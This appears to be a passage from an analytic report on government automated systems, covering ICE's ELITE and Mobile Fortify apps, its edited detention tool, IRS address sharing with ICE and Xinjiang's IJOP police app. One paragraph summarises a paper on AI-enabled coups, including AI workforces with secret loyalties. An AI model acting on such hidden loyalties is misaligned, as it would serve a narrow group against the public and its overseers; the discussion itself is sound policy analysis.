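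Outsiders will also hear mostly about the successful tips. Olson learned of the referral because the stop led to charges, which gave the defence a right to documents. A driver whom police search and release has no criminal case and may never hear of the tip.

### Mistake or structural risk?

The skew in the patrols can arise without anyone intending it, but officials can learn about it, and the Oakland study has been public since 2016. Some departments acted on such concerns. Others disagreed. When Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, its police chief cited budget problems and had earlier rejected the claim that the program unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the Los Angeles Times reports. This dispute about evidence falls well short of the knowledge that Robodebt's managers had.

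The software also forecasts the next entries in the record, as its makers built it to do. If a police chief used it to send patrols where crime is highest and they ended up elsewhere, the mistake would be treating the record as a measure of crime.

Of Shah and colleagues' two terms, "mistake" better describes the loop itself. One competent department could weaken the loop by filtering its data, patrolling some areas at random or leaving out offences that officers mostly discover themselves, but it could not weaken a structural risk on its own. The loop is an unusual mistake, though, because the harm builds up over hundreds of days rather than from a short run of outputs, and each day's map may be reasonable given the record.

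The initial skew in the record is closer to a structural risk. Earlier drug enforcement, residents' distrust of the police and uneven reporting all contributed to it. A department that went back from PredPol to hot-spot maps would still be using the same record.

The Border Patrol stops can't yet be classified as misuse or misalignment. Phelps and Beck meant to cause a stop, so misuse would be the natural label if that stop exceeded their legal authority. CBP declines to discuss its methods, so it is unclear whether any software contributed to the stops or did something its operator didn't want.

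## Human approval of machine suggestions in US immigration enforcement

Governments often defend an AI system by saying that a person makes the final decision. If that is right, the system is only a tool, and whoever approved a wrongful arrest either misused it or made a mistake. The defence was weak for the humanities grants, where officials copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word. It is more plausible at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people inside the United States, because trained officers there have to act on each suggestion themselves. They use one app to decide where to look for people and another to identify those they find.

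### ELITE and the address score

The software company Palantir supplies the first app, Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which went into use in June 2025. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the department's public inventory of AI systems, commercial language models extract addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants. Officers then review the resulting leads and decide which to act on.

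ICE's internal material describes a broader tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the app also draws addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources, and puts possible deportation targets on a map. An officer can select one person or draw a shape around an area to select many, according to The New Republic. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and last known address. IBTimes UK reports that the dossier also includes a reliability score for the address, from 0 to 100.

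An ICE officer whom court papers call J.B. testified under oath that officers using the map head for dense clusters and would not bother with a house that had a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there. "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," J.B. said, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*, adding that officers still had to do their own checks.

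The score estimates whether someone lives at an address, not whether ICE may arrest them. The map shows people with an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony that the term could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities, and could include people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens.

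Suppose the map shows 30 such people at an apartment complex with 200 residents, each with a score of 60. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about 18 of the 30 live there. If a third of those 18 are citizens or lawful residents, 12 people in the complex could be deportable. That may be enough to justify a trip, but a resident picked at random has only a 6% chance of being one of them, so an officer who knows the building is "target rich" still knows very little about any one person leaving it. Perfect address data would raise the chance only to 10%, because all 30 would then live there and 20 of them could be deportable.

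### Mobile Fortify and the face search

ICE began using the Mobile Fortify app in May 2025. An officer uses a phone to scan someone's face, take fingerprints without contact or photograph an identity document. The phone sends the data to CBP, whose systems compare it with existing records, according to *Mobile Fortify*, DHS's inventory entry for the app. The officer gets back possible matches with biographical details. The entry mentions no confidence score. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP runs with technology from the company NEC.

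Searching for a face is harder than checking it against a passport, because the software compares it with every photograph on file. Suppose photographs of two different people wrongly match once in a million comparisons, and there are ten million photographs on file. A search for someone who isn't on file would then produce about ten false matches. Even if the software showed only the closest match, it would be the wrong person.

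DHS's inventory calls the app's results possible matches. But according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. An officer who accepts this claim has no reason to check the match. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) objected that the most recent known DHS policy barred officers from using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement.

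### An arrest in Woodburn

Both apps feature in a lawsuit over arrests in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. The Portland field office sent officers to an apartment complex based on "intelligence". J.B.'s testimony shows that officers used ELITE to find places like this, but it is unclear whether the app produced this tip. One officer called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. The officers read out licence plates to a colleague, who looked up the owners. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, they followed it without confirming who was driving, Biometric Update reports.

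During the operation the officers detained a woman known in court as M-J-M-A-. One of them photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else, and 404 Media reports that both names were wrong. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, that day. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* says ICE released her within days, after her lawyers went to court.

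Officers were already holding her when they scanned her face, so the wrong names did not cause her arrest. But the two results contradicted each other and an officer had doubts, and the officers still detained her. One case can't show how often the app fails, and DHS's inventory gives no error rate.

In February 2026 Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge, barred ICE from making warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the person is likely to escape before the agent can get a warrant. He concluded that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived, and that the plaintiffs would probably prove the practice unlawful. Government lawyers argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had resolved the problem by telling agents to make and document that finding every time. Kasubhai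 doubted that the memo matched how agents had been making arrests. The government appealed in April.

The law requires an officer to have reason to believe both that a person is in the country unlawfully and that they are likely to escape. An address score and a face match provide almost no evidence about the likelihood of escape. The officers had no machine suggestion to approve on that question, and Kasubhai found a pattern of arrests in which they had made no individual judgement about it either.

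### The federal rule on high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI system is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Many uses in law enforcement and biometrics count as high-impact by default, but an agency can decide that a particular use does not.

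Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them for harm and train the staff who use them. They must also provide a fail-safe, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. OMB told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. Froude (2026) points out in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

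In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS thus exempted 46 of the 97 uses that were either listed as high-impact or presumed to be, usually reasoning that the software only supported a human decision.

DHS gives two reasons for ELITE being one of the 46. The first is that the AI only outputs addresses in a standard format. The second is that officers validate this output before they act, so enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. The first reason is stronger than critics tend to allow, because an officer can check an address that a language model has taken from a warrant by opening the warrant, and on DHS's description the AI does nothing else. But this describes only one component of ELITE,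 and officers in Oregon used the finished map to choose neighbourhoods. A department that assesses only the AI component can find it harmless without ever assessing how officers use the whole system.

The second reason depends on which decision is in question. If officers do investigate before arresting someone, ELITE's output may well not be a principal basis for the arrest. It is much more likely to be a principal basis for choosing which apartment complex to visit. Whether a visit by armed officers has a significant effect on residents' rights is debatable, but in Woodburn the visit led to the arrests.

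Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, objects to the idea of independent review. She argues that people cannot unsee an output, and that the software has already left out some information before they look. Her clearest example is the surveillance towers on the border, which use AI to alert agents when a person comes into view. DHS exempted the towers because the AI only reports that something is there. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. Agents can dismiss a false alarm after driving out to it, but they cannot review the people a tower missed.

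Froude overstates when she writes that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, because Mobile Fortify has that label. The label had little effect at first. In January 2026, eight months after ICE started using the app, all the safeguards were still in progress, including testing, training and the appeal process. Officers had scanned M-J-M-A-'s face three months earlier.

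DHS posted an update in July that lists Mobile Fortify as now having sufficient monitoring but gives no results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In the same update, DHS moved other systems out of the high-impact category. For one of them, a CBP app for travellers, it gave no reason and deleted its earlier list of safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

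In September DHS revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that a waiver needs no independent review and never expires (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

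### Do reviewers catch the errors?

DHS's argument depends on officers noticing when the software is wrong. Officers might instead show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Froude offers no experiments, but other researchers have run several with officials or on closely related tasks, and the results are more mixed than either side suggests.

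*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested the task most like Mobile Fortify's, choosing among faces that software has found. It used a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a list of the software's candidates and had to pick out the person in the application photograph or say that nobody matched. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so people can learn to do this. The errors came from a lack of skill, so even a reviewer who completely distrusted the machine could have made them.

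In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested directly for deference by asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw an earlier decision on whether the faces matched, labeled as coming from a computer or a person. These labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale. Volunteers were no worse at telling faces apart, but they were more likely to call a pair a match if the earlier decision was a match. The source of the decision made no difference, even though volunteers said they trusted people less at this task.

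Officials in the Netherlands also showed no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave advice from either an algorithm or a human expert to 1,345 civil servants and two samples of the public, of 605 and 904 people, along with warning signs that the advice might be wrong. Neither the civil servants nor the public followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the sample of 904, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them alert to discrimination. The comparison does not show whether people defer too much to advice of every kind.

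Police officers may instead use software to confirm what they already think. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Such officers might well overrule a foolish suggestion. But a team that already expects to find people to deport in a farm town will probably not question a map full of pins there.

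The best evidence that reviewers can correct a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child abuse hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the staff were deciding real cases, this finding deserves more weight than one based on hypothetical cases.

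### When approval shows who is responsible

The hotline staff had information independent of the score because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. The officer in Woodburn checked one face search against another from the same app, which gave little independent confirmation. According to the court, fingerprinting would have settled the woman's identity. Waiting for her prints would have taken the officers some time.

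An ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, Biometric Update reports. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves only an hour for each arrest, including the surveillance, the stop and the paperwork. The target also counts only arrests, so an officer who lets a doubtful match go gets no credit, even if the decision was right. This puts pressure on officers to accept matches even if nobody punishes them for refusing.

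A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. Michael McDonald was the only official on record as objecting, and DOGE's staff had rejected his advice, but the notices ending the humanities grants carried his name. Anyone who used that name to decide who was responsible would have blamed him.

Reviewers' approval shows who is responsible when they have independent information, enough time, and the power to say no without reason to fear reprisal. An officer who arrests the wrong person under those conditions has made an error, or has misused the tool if the officer knew better. When those conditions are missing, most of the responsibility moves to whoever set the target, bought the app or told officers that a match was definitive. The officer is still partly responsible, since nobody forced the team in Woodburn to follow a van without checking who was driving.

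An agency that relies on human review could test it by mixing in some suggestions it knows to be false and counting how many officers catch. The rejection rate alone does not measure how well reviewers catch errors. If 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 100 at random will catch only about 10 of the wrong ones, while a reviewer who rejects only 80, all of them wrong, will catch 80. DHS's inventory entries for the two apps report no test using known false suggestions, although the department's exemption for ELITE depends on how well officers check its leads.

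In the Woodburn case, better software would not have helped much. A perfect face search would have given officers the right name for a woman they had already detained, and a perfect map would still have shown citizens alongside people ICE could deport. ELITE did what the agency wanted, and an officer noticed Mobile Fortify's wrong names and did not act on them. A more careful officer might have let the van go, but would have had the same target to meet the next morning. If the appeal court agrees with Kasubhai that the arrests followed a practice, misuse is a fair description of what the agency did, but a poor one of what one officer did with a phone. An investigator who looked only for the human who approved the arrest would stop at that officer rather than examine the agency.

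## Officials who change a system or its purpose

In Woodburn, ICE officers used two apps more or less as the agency intended. Other systems start out serving one public purpose and end up serving another, although nobody has broken into them and the software still works. Operator capture is a working term here for control of a functioning system passing to, or being used by, people whose aims depart from its mandate. It takes three forms, which can occur together:

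- Officials alter the system, for example by removing one of the answers it can give.
- Officials turn its data to a new use, while the system itself keeps running as before.
- Officials replace or bypass the people who run it, as when DOGE staff without legal authority chose which humanities grants to end.

Capture differs from hacking because the officials in these cases have authorized access through their jobs, so better computer security would not keep them out.

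A lawful change of policy is much harder to tell apart from capture. Voters sometimes elect a government because it promises to enforce a law more strictly, and its officials then have good reason to edit the systems that enforce that law. American administrative law helps somewhat, because it lets an agency change its policy if the new one stays within the statute and the agency acknowledges the change and gives reasons. An agency might not announce a lawful edit, so silence alone doesn't prove capture. But officials who deny any change can hardly claim to be carrying out the voters' choice.

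### ICE's detention tool

ICE may release most people it arrests inside the United States while their immigration cases proceed, unless a criminal conviction makes detention mandatory. An officer has to decide within 48 hours, and anyone detained usually waits weeks or months to see an immigration judge. In 2013 the agency introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a program to help officers decide. Officers ask each person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to NYCLU's court filing *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2018). The program weighs family ties, community connections, time in the country and criminal history, as The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) explains.

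The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence office, sued ICE in 2020. The federal judge Alvin Hellerstein summarises their account of the tool in *Velesaca v. Wolf*. At first, it could recommend release on a promise to appear, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the option of release on bond in 2015 and release on a promise to appear in mid-2017. After that, the tool could recommend only detention without bond or referral to a supervisor.

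DHS said it made the 2017 edit to follow President Trump's executive order ending "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. In 2018, ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke confirmed the edit but said the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, a claim that conflicts with the lawsuit. He also said deportation officers always made the final decision and could override the tool.

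David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed ICE records that the NYCLU had obtained. He wrote that the tool "appears" to have lost its bond recommendation around 2015, which supports the lawsuit without quite settling the matter. He also counted the New York field office's final decisions:

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released without bond | 16% | Under 2% |
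| Everyone: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low flight risk and low danger: released without bond | 40% (348 of 874) | 3% (9 of 322) |
| Low flight risk and low danger: bond set | 7% (61 of 874) | 1% (3 of 322) |

Before June 2017, 47% of low-risk people were released or received a bond. For the later period, Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) gives the complaint's figure as 3%, while The Bronx Defenders give 4%. The lower figure probably leaves out the three people who received a bond, since including them brings the total to 3.7%.

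### The edit and the no-release policy

In Hausman's figures, the share of low-risk people ICE decided to detain rose from 53% to 97%. The Intercept instead presents this rise as a change in what the algorithm recommended. The plaintiffs argued that the New York office had also adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody, and the edit and the policy began at about the same time.

The policy probably explains most of the fall. ABA Journal cites a 2015 DHS report which found that by December 2013 the tool was recommending release only 0.6% of the time. Removing those recommendations would have cut releases by less than one percentage point, even if officers had followed all of them, but in New York the share of arrested people who were released or received a bond fell by about 27 points. The 0.6% may not be typical of New York, and losing the bond recommendation could account for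 more of the fall, but officers must have been making many release decisions without a recommendation to release.

ICE's own defence supports the same conclusion. Its lawyers argued that the tool had increasingly referred cases to supervisors. The software did not recommend detention in those cases, so a supervisor who detained someone was not following it. The lawyers also said that officers had come to depart from the tool's recommendations more often. The Intercept reports that the New York office did so in less than 1% of cases after 2017, so any increase must have been tiny.

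The edit may still have mattered indirectly. As the NYCLU points out, officers now had to override a recommendation to detain before they could release someone. They may have been reluctant to explain an override to their boss. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs also say that the 2017 edit rated long-term residents as high risks. That would fit Hausman's data, in which the share of people rated low on both risks fell from 6.5% to 4.7% even though ICE was arresting more people with no criminal record.

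Other field offices used the same edited tool, so comparing their release rates with New York's would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the local policy. If releases fell much further in New York than elsewhere, the local policy would be the more likely cause.

### How the lawsuit ended

ICE denied having a no-release policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, declared that officers considered each case individually. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charges, and that released immigrants nationwide were increasingly missing their hearings. Hellerstein answered that this did not explain an abrupt change around 2017, because ICE did not claim that the people it arrested had suddenly become more dangerous.

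On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein ruled that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and barred the office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. ICE had agreed that officers must judge each person individually and insisted that they were doing so. It had not argued that the alleged policy would be lawful.

The case, by then called *Velesaca v. Decker*, ended in a settlement in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case, document each assessment and train its officers, but still denied ever having a no-release policy. In March 2025 the plaintiffs returned to court. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. If the allegation is right, the practice did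 not depend on the administration that made the 2017 edit, because President Biden was in office for most of that period. A judge later ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan and extended the monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

The second form of capture, in which officials put data already collected to a new use, is easiest to see in the tax system. In 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list", Congress made tax information confidential. One exception lets the IRS give another agency certain information for a criminal case unrelated to tax. The other agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address and a specific reason for the request. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use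 it only for that case.

In 2025 ICE made three requests, which U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes:

| Date of request | What ICE wanted | What the IRS did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Addresses, relatives and other data for about 700,000 people with deportation orders | Refused |
| Mid-June | Data on ICE's "full alien population" of over 7 million | Refused |
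| 27 June | Last known addresses of about 1.28 million people | Disclosed about 47,000 addresses on 7 August |

In April, between the first two requests, the two departments signed an agreement on how ICE could ask for addresses. FedScoop reports that the signing led to the acting IRS commissioner's departure. When the IRS questioned the mid-June request, an ICE official said the agency was conducting criminal investigations but mainly wanted to "enrich" its data with recent addresses.

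An IRS official whom the court calls A.D. had overseen the second refusal. When the third request came in, he told staff to send nothing without his approval. Treasury officials then told the IRS to seek approval from someone else, A.M., who gave it the same day. The case therefore also involves the third form of capture, although the Treasury bypassed A.D. rather than replacing him. The plaintiffs say the IRS had pushed out other senior people who opposed wider data sharing, including about 50 technology executives. The government denied having any general policy of sharing tax data.

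The IRS wrote a program to compare ICE's list with its own records. If ICE supplied a taxpayer number, the program released the person's address when the name and number matched, without comparing addresses. About 90% of the disclosures happened this way. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, which might be a ZIP code. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) found that the program had accepted entries with a note that the person had refused to provide an address, followed by a ZIP code of 11111. If there was no taxpayer number, the program required an exact match, so "AVE" did not match "AVENUE". The IRS estimates that fewer than 5% of the disclosures, or at most about 2,400, were based on incomplete addresses.

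TIGTA also found that ICE had not met the IRS's standards for protecting tax data before it signed the agreement. Problems found in a 2023 security review were still unresolved when ICE received the addresses. ICE had missed three consecutive deadlines to submit a plan for fixing them, and the plan it submitted in July 2025 gave no completion date. TIGTA redacted the number and nature of the problems and did not assess whether the agreement was legal.

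The courts judged the agreement separately from the way the IRS carried it out. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement (Edwards, 2026). The statute allows the IRS to disclose addresses, and the panel refused to add limits that Congress had not written (Congressional Research Service, *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*, 2026). But in September, another panel of the same court upheld an order blocking the IRS's procedure. The IRS had not required ICE to supply a real address, and it had accepted ICE's claim that one employee was personally and directly engaged in about 1.28 million criminal matters.

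The Trump administration argued that the order hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote, "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The government also said the IRS was entitled to rely on ICE's assurances and had shared some information by mistake, according to the court record and Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. A court in Massachusetts separately barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses, and the government has appealed.

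### One edit in place of many officials

The Google DeepMind researchers note that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people. In an agency, any of those people might refuse, complain or talk to a journalist. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops the order is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If software does most of the work and only three officials have to cooperate, the chance rises to about 86%.

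The tax case fits this argument well. If clerks had spent ten minutes on each of ICE's 1.28 million records, the job would have taken about 120 working years, and many of them would have noticed that the address field contained "refused". The IRS program finished within six weeks. The district court accepted that software could do some of the checking, but held that a person must judge whether a reason is specific.

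A leader who picks the reviewer can keep asking until somebody agrees. If three reviewers each have an 80% chance of refusing and decide independently, at least one will agree about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Officials don't decide independently, because they watch what their colleagues do and fear for their jobs. ICE's third request was narrower than its second, so the IRS did not ask every reviewer the same question, but going around A.D. removed an obstacle that no software had removed.

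The detention tool supports the argument less well, because ICE officers still took part in every decision and the New York office detained almost everyone anyway. If ordinary officers will carry out such a policy, automating their work removes a safeguard that was already weak.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which concerns much more capable systems. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and AI that could do those jobs would remove the need. They worry about AI workforces loyal to whoever heads an institution, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Neither ICE's questionnaire nor the IRS's matching program comes close to this, but in both cases, as in such a coup, people at the top depend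 less on the consent of those below them.

Software also leaves records, which can make abuse easier to prove. Hausman could count thousands of decisions, and Hellerstein concluded that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". If dozens of New York officers had quietly grown stricter using paper files, the plaintiffs would have struggled to show a policy. TIGTA could also examine the IRS's matching rules and find the false ZIP codes.

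But records usually help a court stop an abuse only after it has begun, whereas a clerk who refuses to take part can prevent it. The NYCLU requested ICE's records in July 2018, had to sue for them that December, and won its injunction in March 2020, almost three years after the edit. The IRS had already disclosed the addresses when the first court blocked the procedure. The agency involved also holds the records. The Intercept reports that people in ICE detention learned neither their risk rating nor what the tool had recommended.

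### Misuse or a dispute over the mandate

In New York, someone in control probably did intend harm beyond the mandate. Somebody must have wanted officers to stop releasing people, and ICE itself accepted that the law requires individual decisions. Whether the 2017 edit alone shows such intent is more debatable, because it followed a public executive order and officers could still release people.

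In the tax case, officials clearly wanted the addresses, but that doesn't show they knew the disclosure was unlawful. A.M. had approved it, and a trial judge had earlier found the agreement legal. The Treasury's decision to bypass A.D. looks worse, and may have been a deliberate attempt to get a more agreeable answer. Officials would find it much harder to plead ignorance next time, because the appeals court wrote that the IRS was "on notice twice over" and pointed to criminal penalties for wilful disclosure, FedScoop reports.

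Both systems did largely what their operators wanted. ICE's tool stopped recommending release because ICE had removed the option. The IRS says that accepting incomplete addresses was a mistake, but the program applied the checks that IRS staff had written.

Replacing the operator would have prevented most of the harm in both cases. With the same software, a field office director acting in good faith could have told officers to override the tool for low-risk people. A.D. had already refused one unlawful request and might well have refused the next. Correcting the software would have prevented less. Restoring the release recommendation would not have ended the no-release policy, and even with proper address checks, one employee would still supposedly have been working on more than a million cases.

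When the mandate is settled and officials knowingly exceed it, capture is misuse. The New York policy fits this description if Hellerstein's finding is right. The term "capture" is still useful, mainly because it draws attention to how officials exceeded the mandate, and so to remedies other than vetting users. For example, a legislature could require outside approval before an agency removes one of a system's possible answers, or forbid political appointees to choose a new legal reviewer after the first one objects.

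When people disagree about what the mandate allows, calling a change "capture" assumes that the mandate forbids it. Critics could have used the word for the whole April 2025 agreement between the IRS and ICE, but the appeals court later found that the statute probably permits it. One way to guard against this assumption is to imagine the opposite edit. If a government sympathetic to immigrants changed the detention tool so that it could never recommend detention, and told officers to release everyone, the government would break the same rule that officers must judge each case individually. Anyone who would call only one of these edits capture is objecting to the policy rather than to a breach of the mandate.

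The mandate can also change. If Congress amended the tax law to let ICE collect addresses in bulk, an identical transfer would no longer count as capture, but the people whose addresses ICE received would be no better off.

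## Who decides what counts as misuse when the user is a government

If Congress can make an unlawful transfer of tax addresses lawful by rewriting a statute, then whether officials have misused a system depends partly on who writes the rules. This rarely matters for private users. A fraudster who clones a voice breaks the developer's terms as well as the criminal law, and no court or treaty would protect the fraud. When the user is a government, the standards can disagree, and the government writes some of them itself. There are four to choose from:

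- The developer's terms of use are part of a contract. The company can change them quickly, but they bind only customers who accept them.
- Domestic law consists of statutes and regulations, which a government and its legislature can change.
- Constitutional limits bind the legislature too, but only as far as independent courts hear cases and officials obey the rulings.
- International human rights law covers people in every country, and no government can rewrite it alone. Usually nobody can enforce it either.

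### The police app in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to collect data on residents and tell officers whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) closely examines the phone app that connects officers to the system. The organisation obtained a version of the app dated November 2017 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no login and never saw the central system. They could read the app's forms and source code, but they could not tell how many people the system flagged or how it combined the data.

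Officers used the forms to record a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation, religious status, bank account and relatives, and the colour and number plate of their car. They filled in the forms during home visits, on the street and in "political education" camps. The system seems to have collected other data automatically. It tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and drew on records of electricity use and petrol purchases. Gates at some checkpoints also read identifying numbers from phones without their owners' knowledge.

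Much of what the system treated as suspicious was lawful and ordinary:

| What triggered an investigation | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| Using an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether the person had bought an appliance, was renovating, was a farmer or had no explanation |
| A car disappearing from the network | Whether the owner had sold it, lent it, left it unused or driven it out of Xinjiang |
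| Buying petrol for a car registered to somebody else | Why the driver and the owner were different people |
| Staying abroad "too long" | The country, the reasons, any contacts there and what was on the person's phone |
| Having a relative with a new phone number | Why the relative had opened the account |

The app also listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a person does online. Avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours counted as suspicious too.

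After each visit, the officer reported whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. When a checkpoint recognised someone on a list, the app could display instructions to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. A woman Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said that officers found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them that new phones came with it in the country where he lived, and she sent him the receipt they asked for. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a camp. Another man, Alim, said that after his release from detention he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and police advised him to stay out of public places. These interviews cannot show how often such things happened, but they match the instructions in the app's code.

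The Chinese government says it needs aggressive surveillance to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered violent attacks, including the bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, in 2014. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014, and officials claim their systems target terrorists "with precision". The government has described the camps as vocational training centres.

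The claim of precision is hard to believe. Estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible place the number of people in the camps at up to one million, or as many as 77 for every terrorist the government says it arrested. Most of the listed behaviour has no clear connection with terrorism, although some of the app's instructions concern it, such as one to look for relatives of people who had blown themselves up. The government also tightly controls information about the violence, so outsiders cannot check its figures.

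Much of the system apparently worked by simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". Like Robodebt's formula, these had no goals. But Robodebt produced false debts when its managers wanted real ones, whereas the Xinjiang system correctly identified people who used WhatsApp, as its operators intended, and better software would have found more of them. This was not operator capture either, because the authorities who set up the system also directed it.

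Replacing the officers who made the visits would have changed little, because the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty during the security campaign. Different leaders could have ended the harm by changing the criteria. This is the clearest case of misuse so far on the evidence about intention and control, if locking people up for lawful behaviour counts as a harmful end. The Chinese government would dispute that description, so calling it misuse requires a standard that does not depend on the government's approval.

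### Which standard condemns the system

A developer's terms of use could not have provided that standard. The supplier belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor that had announced the project in 2016 as a way to predict terrorism. The developer and the operator wanted the same thing, so this is not misuse as the Google DeepMind researchers define it.

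Human Rights Watch concludes that many of the surveillance practices, and perhaps all of them, appear to be illegal under China's own laws. If so, condemning them does not require an outside standard. State security legislation gives agencies broad powers to gather intelligence, but only crime investigators may search people's phones, and they must be working on a specific case and have a warrant. No Chinese law makes it a crime to use WhatsApp or defines how long a trip abroad may last, and Article 40 of the constitution protects the privacy of correspondence.

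In practice these rules gave residents no protection. China has no independent judiciary, the police ministry answers only to the Communist Party, and people had no formal way to learn what information the system held about them. The government could also amend any statute that restricted it. The system may have violated domestic law, but nobody in Xinjiang could get a court to rule that it had.

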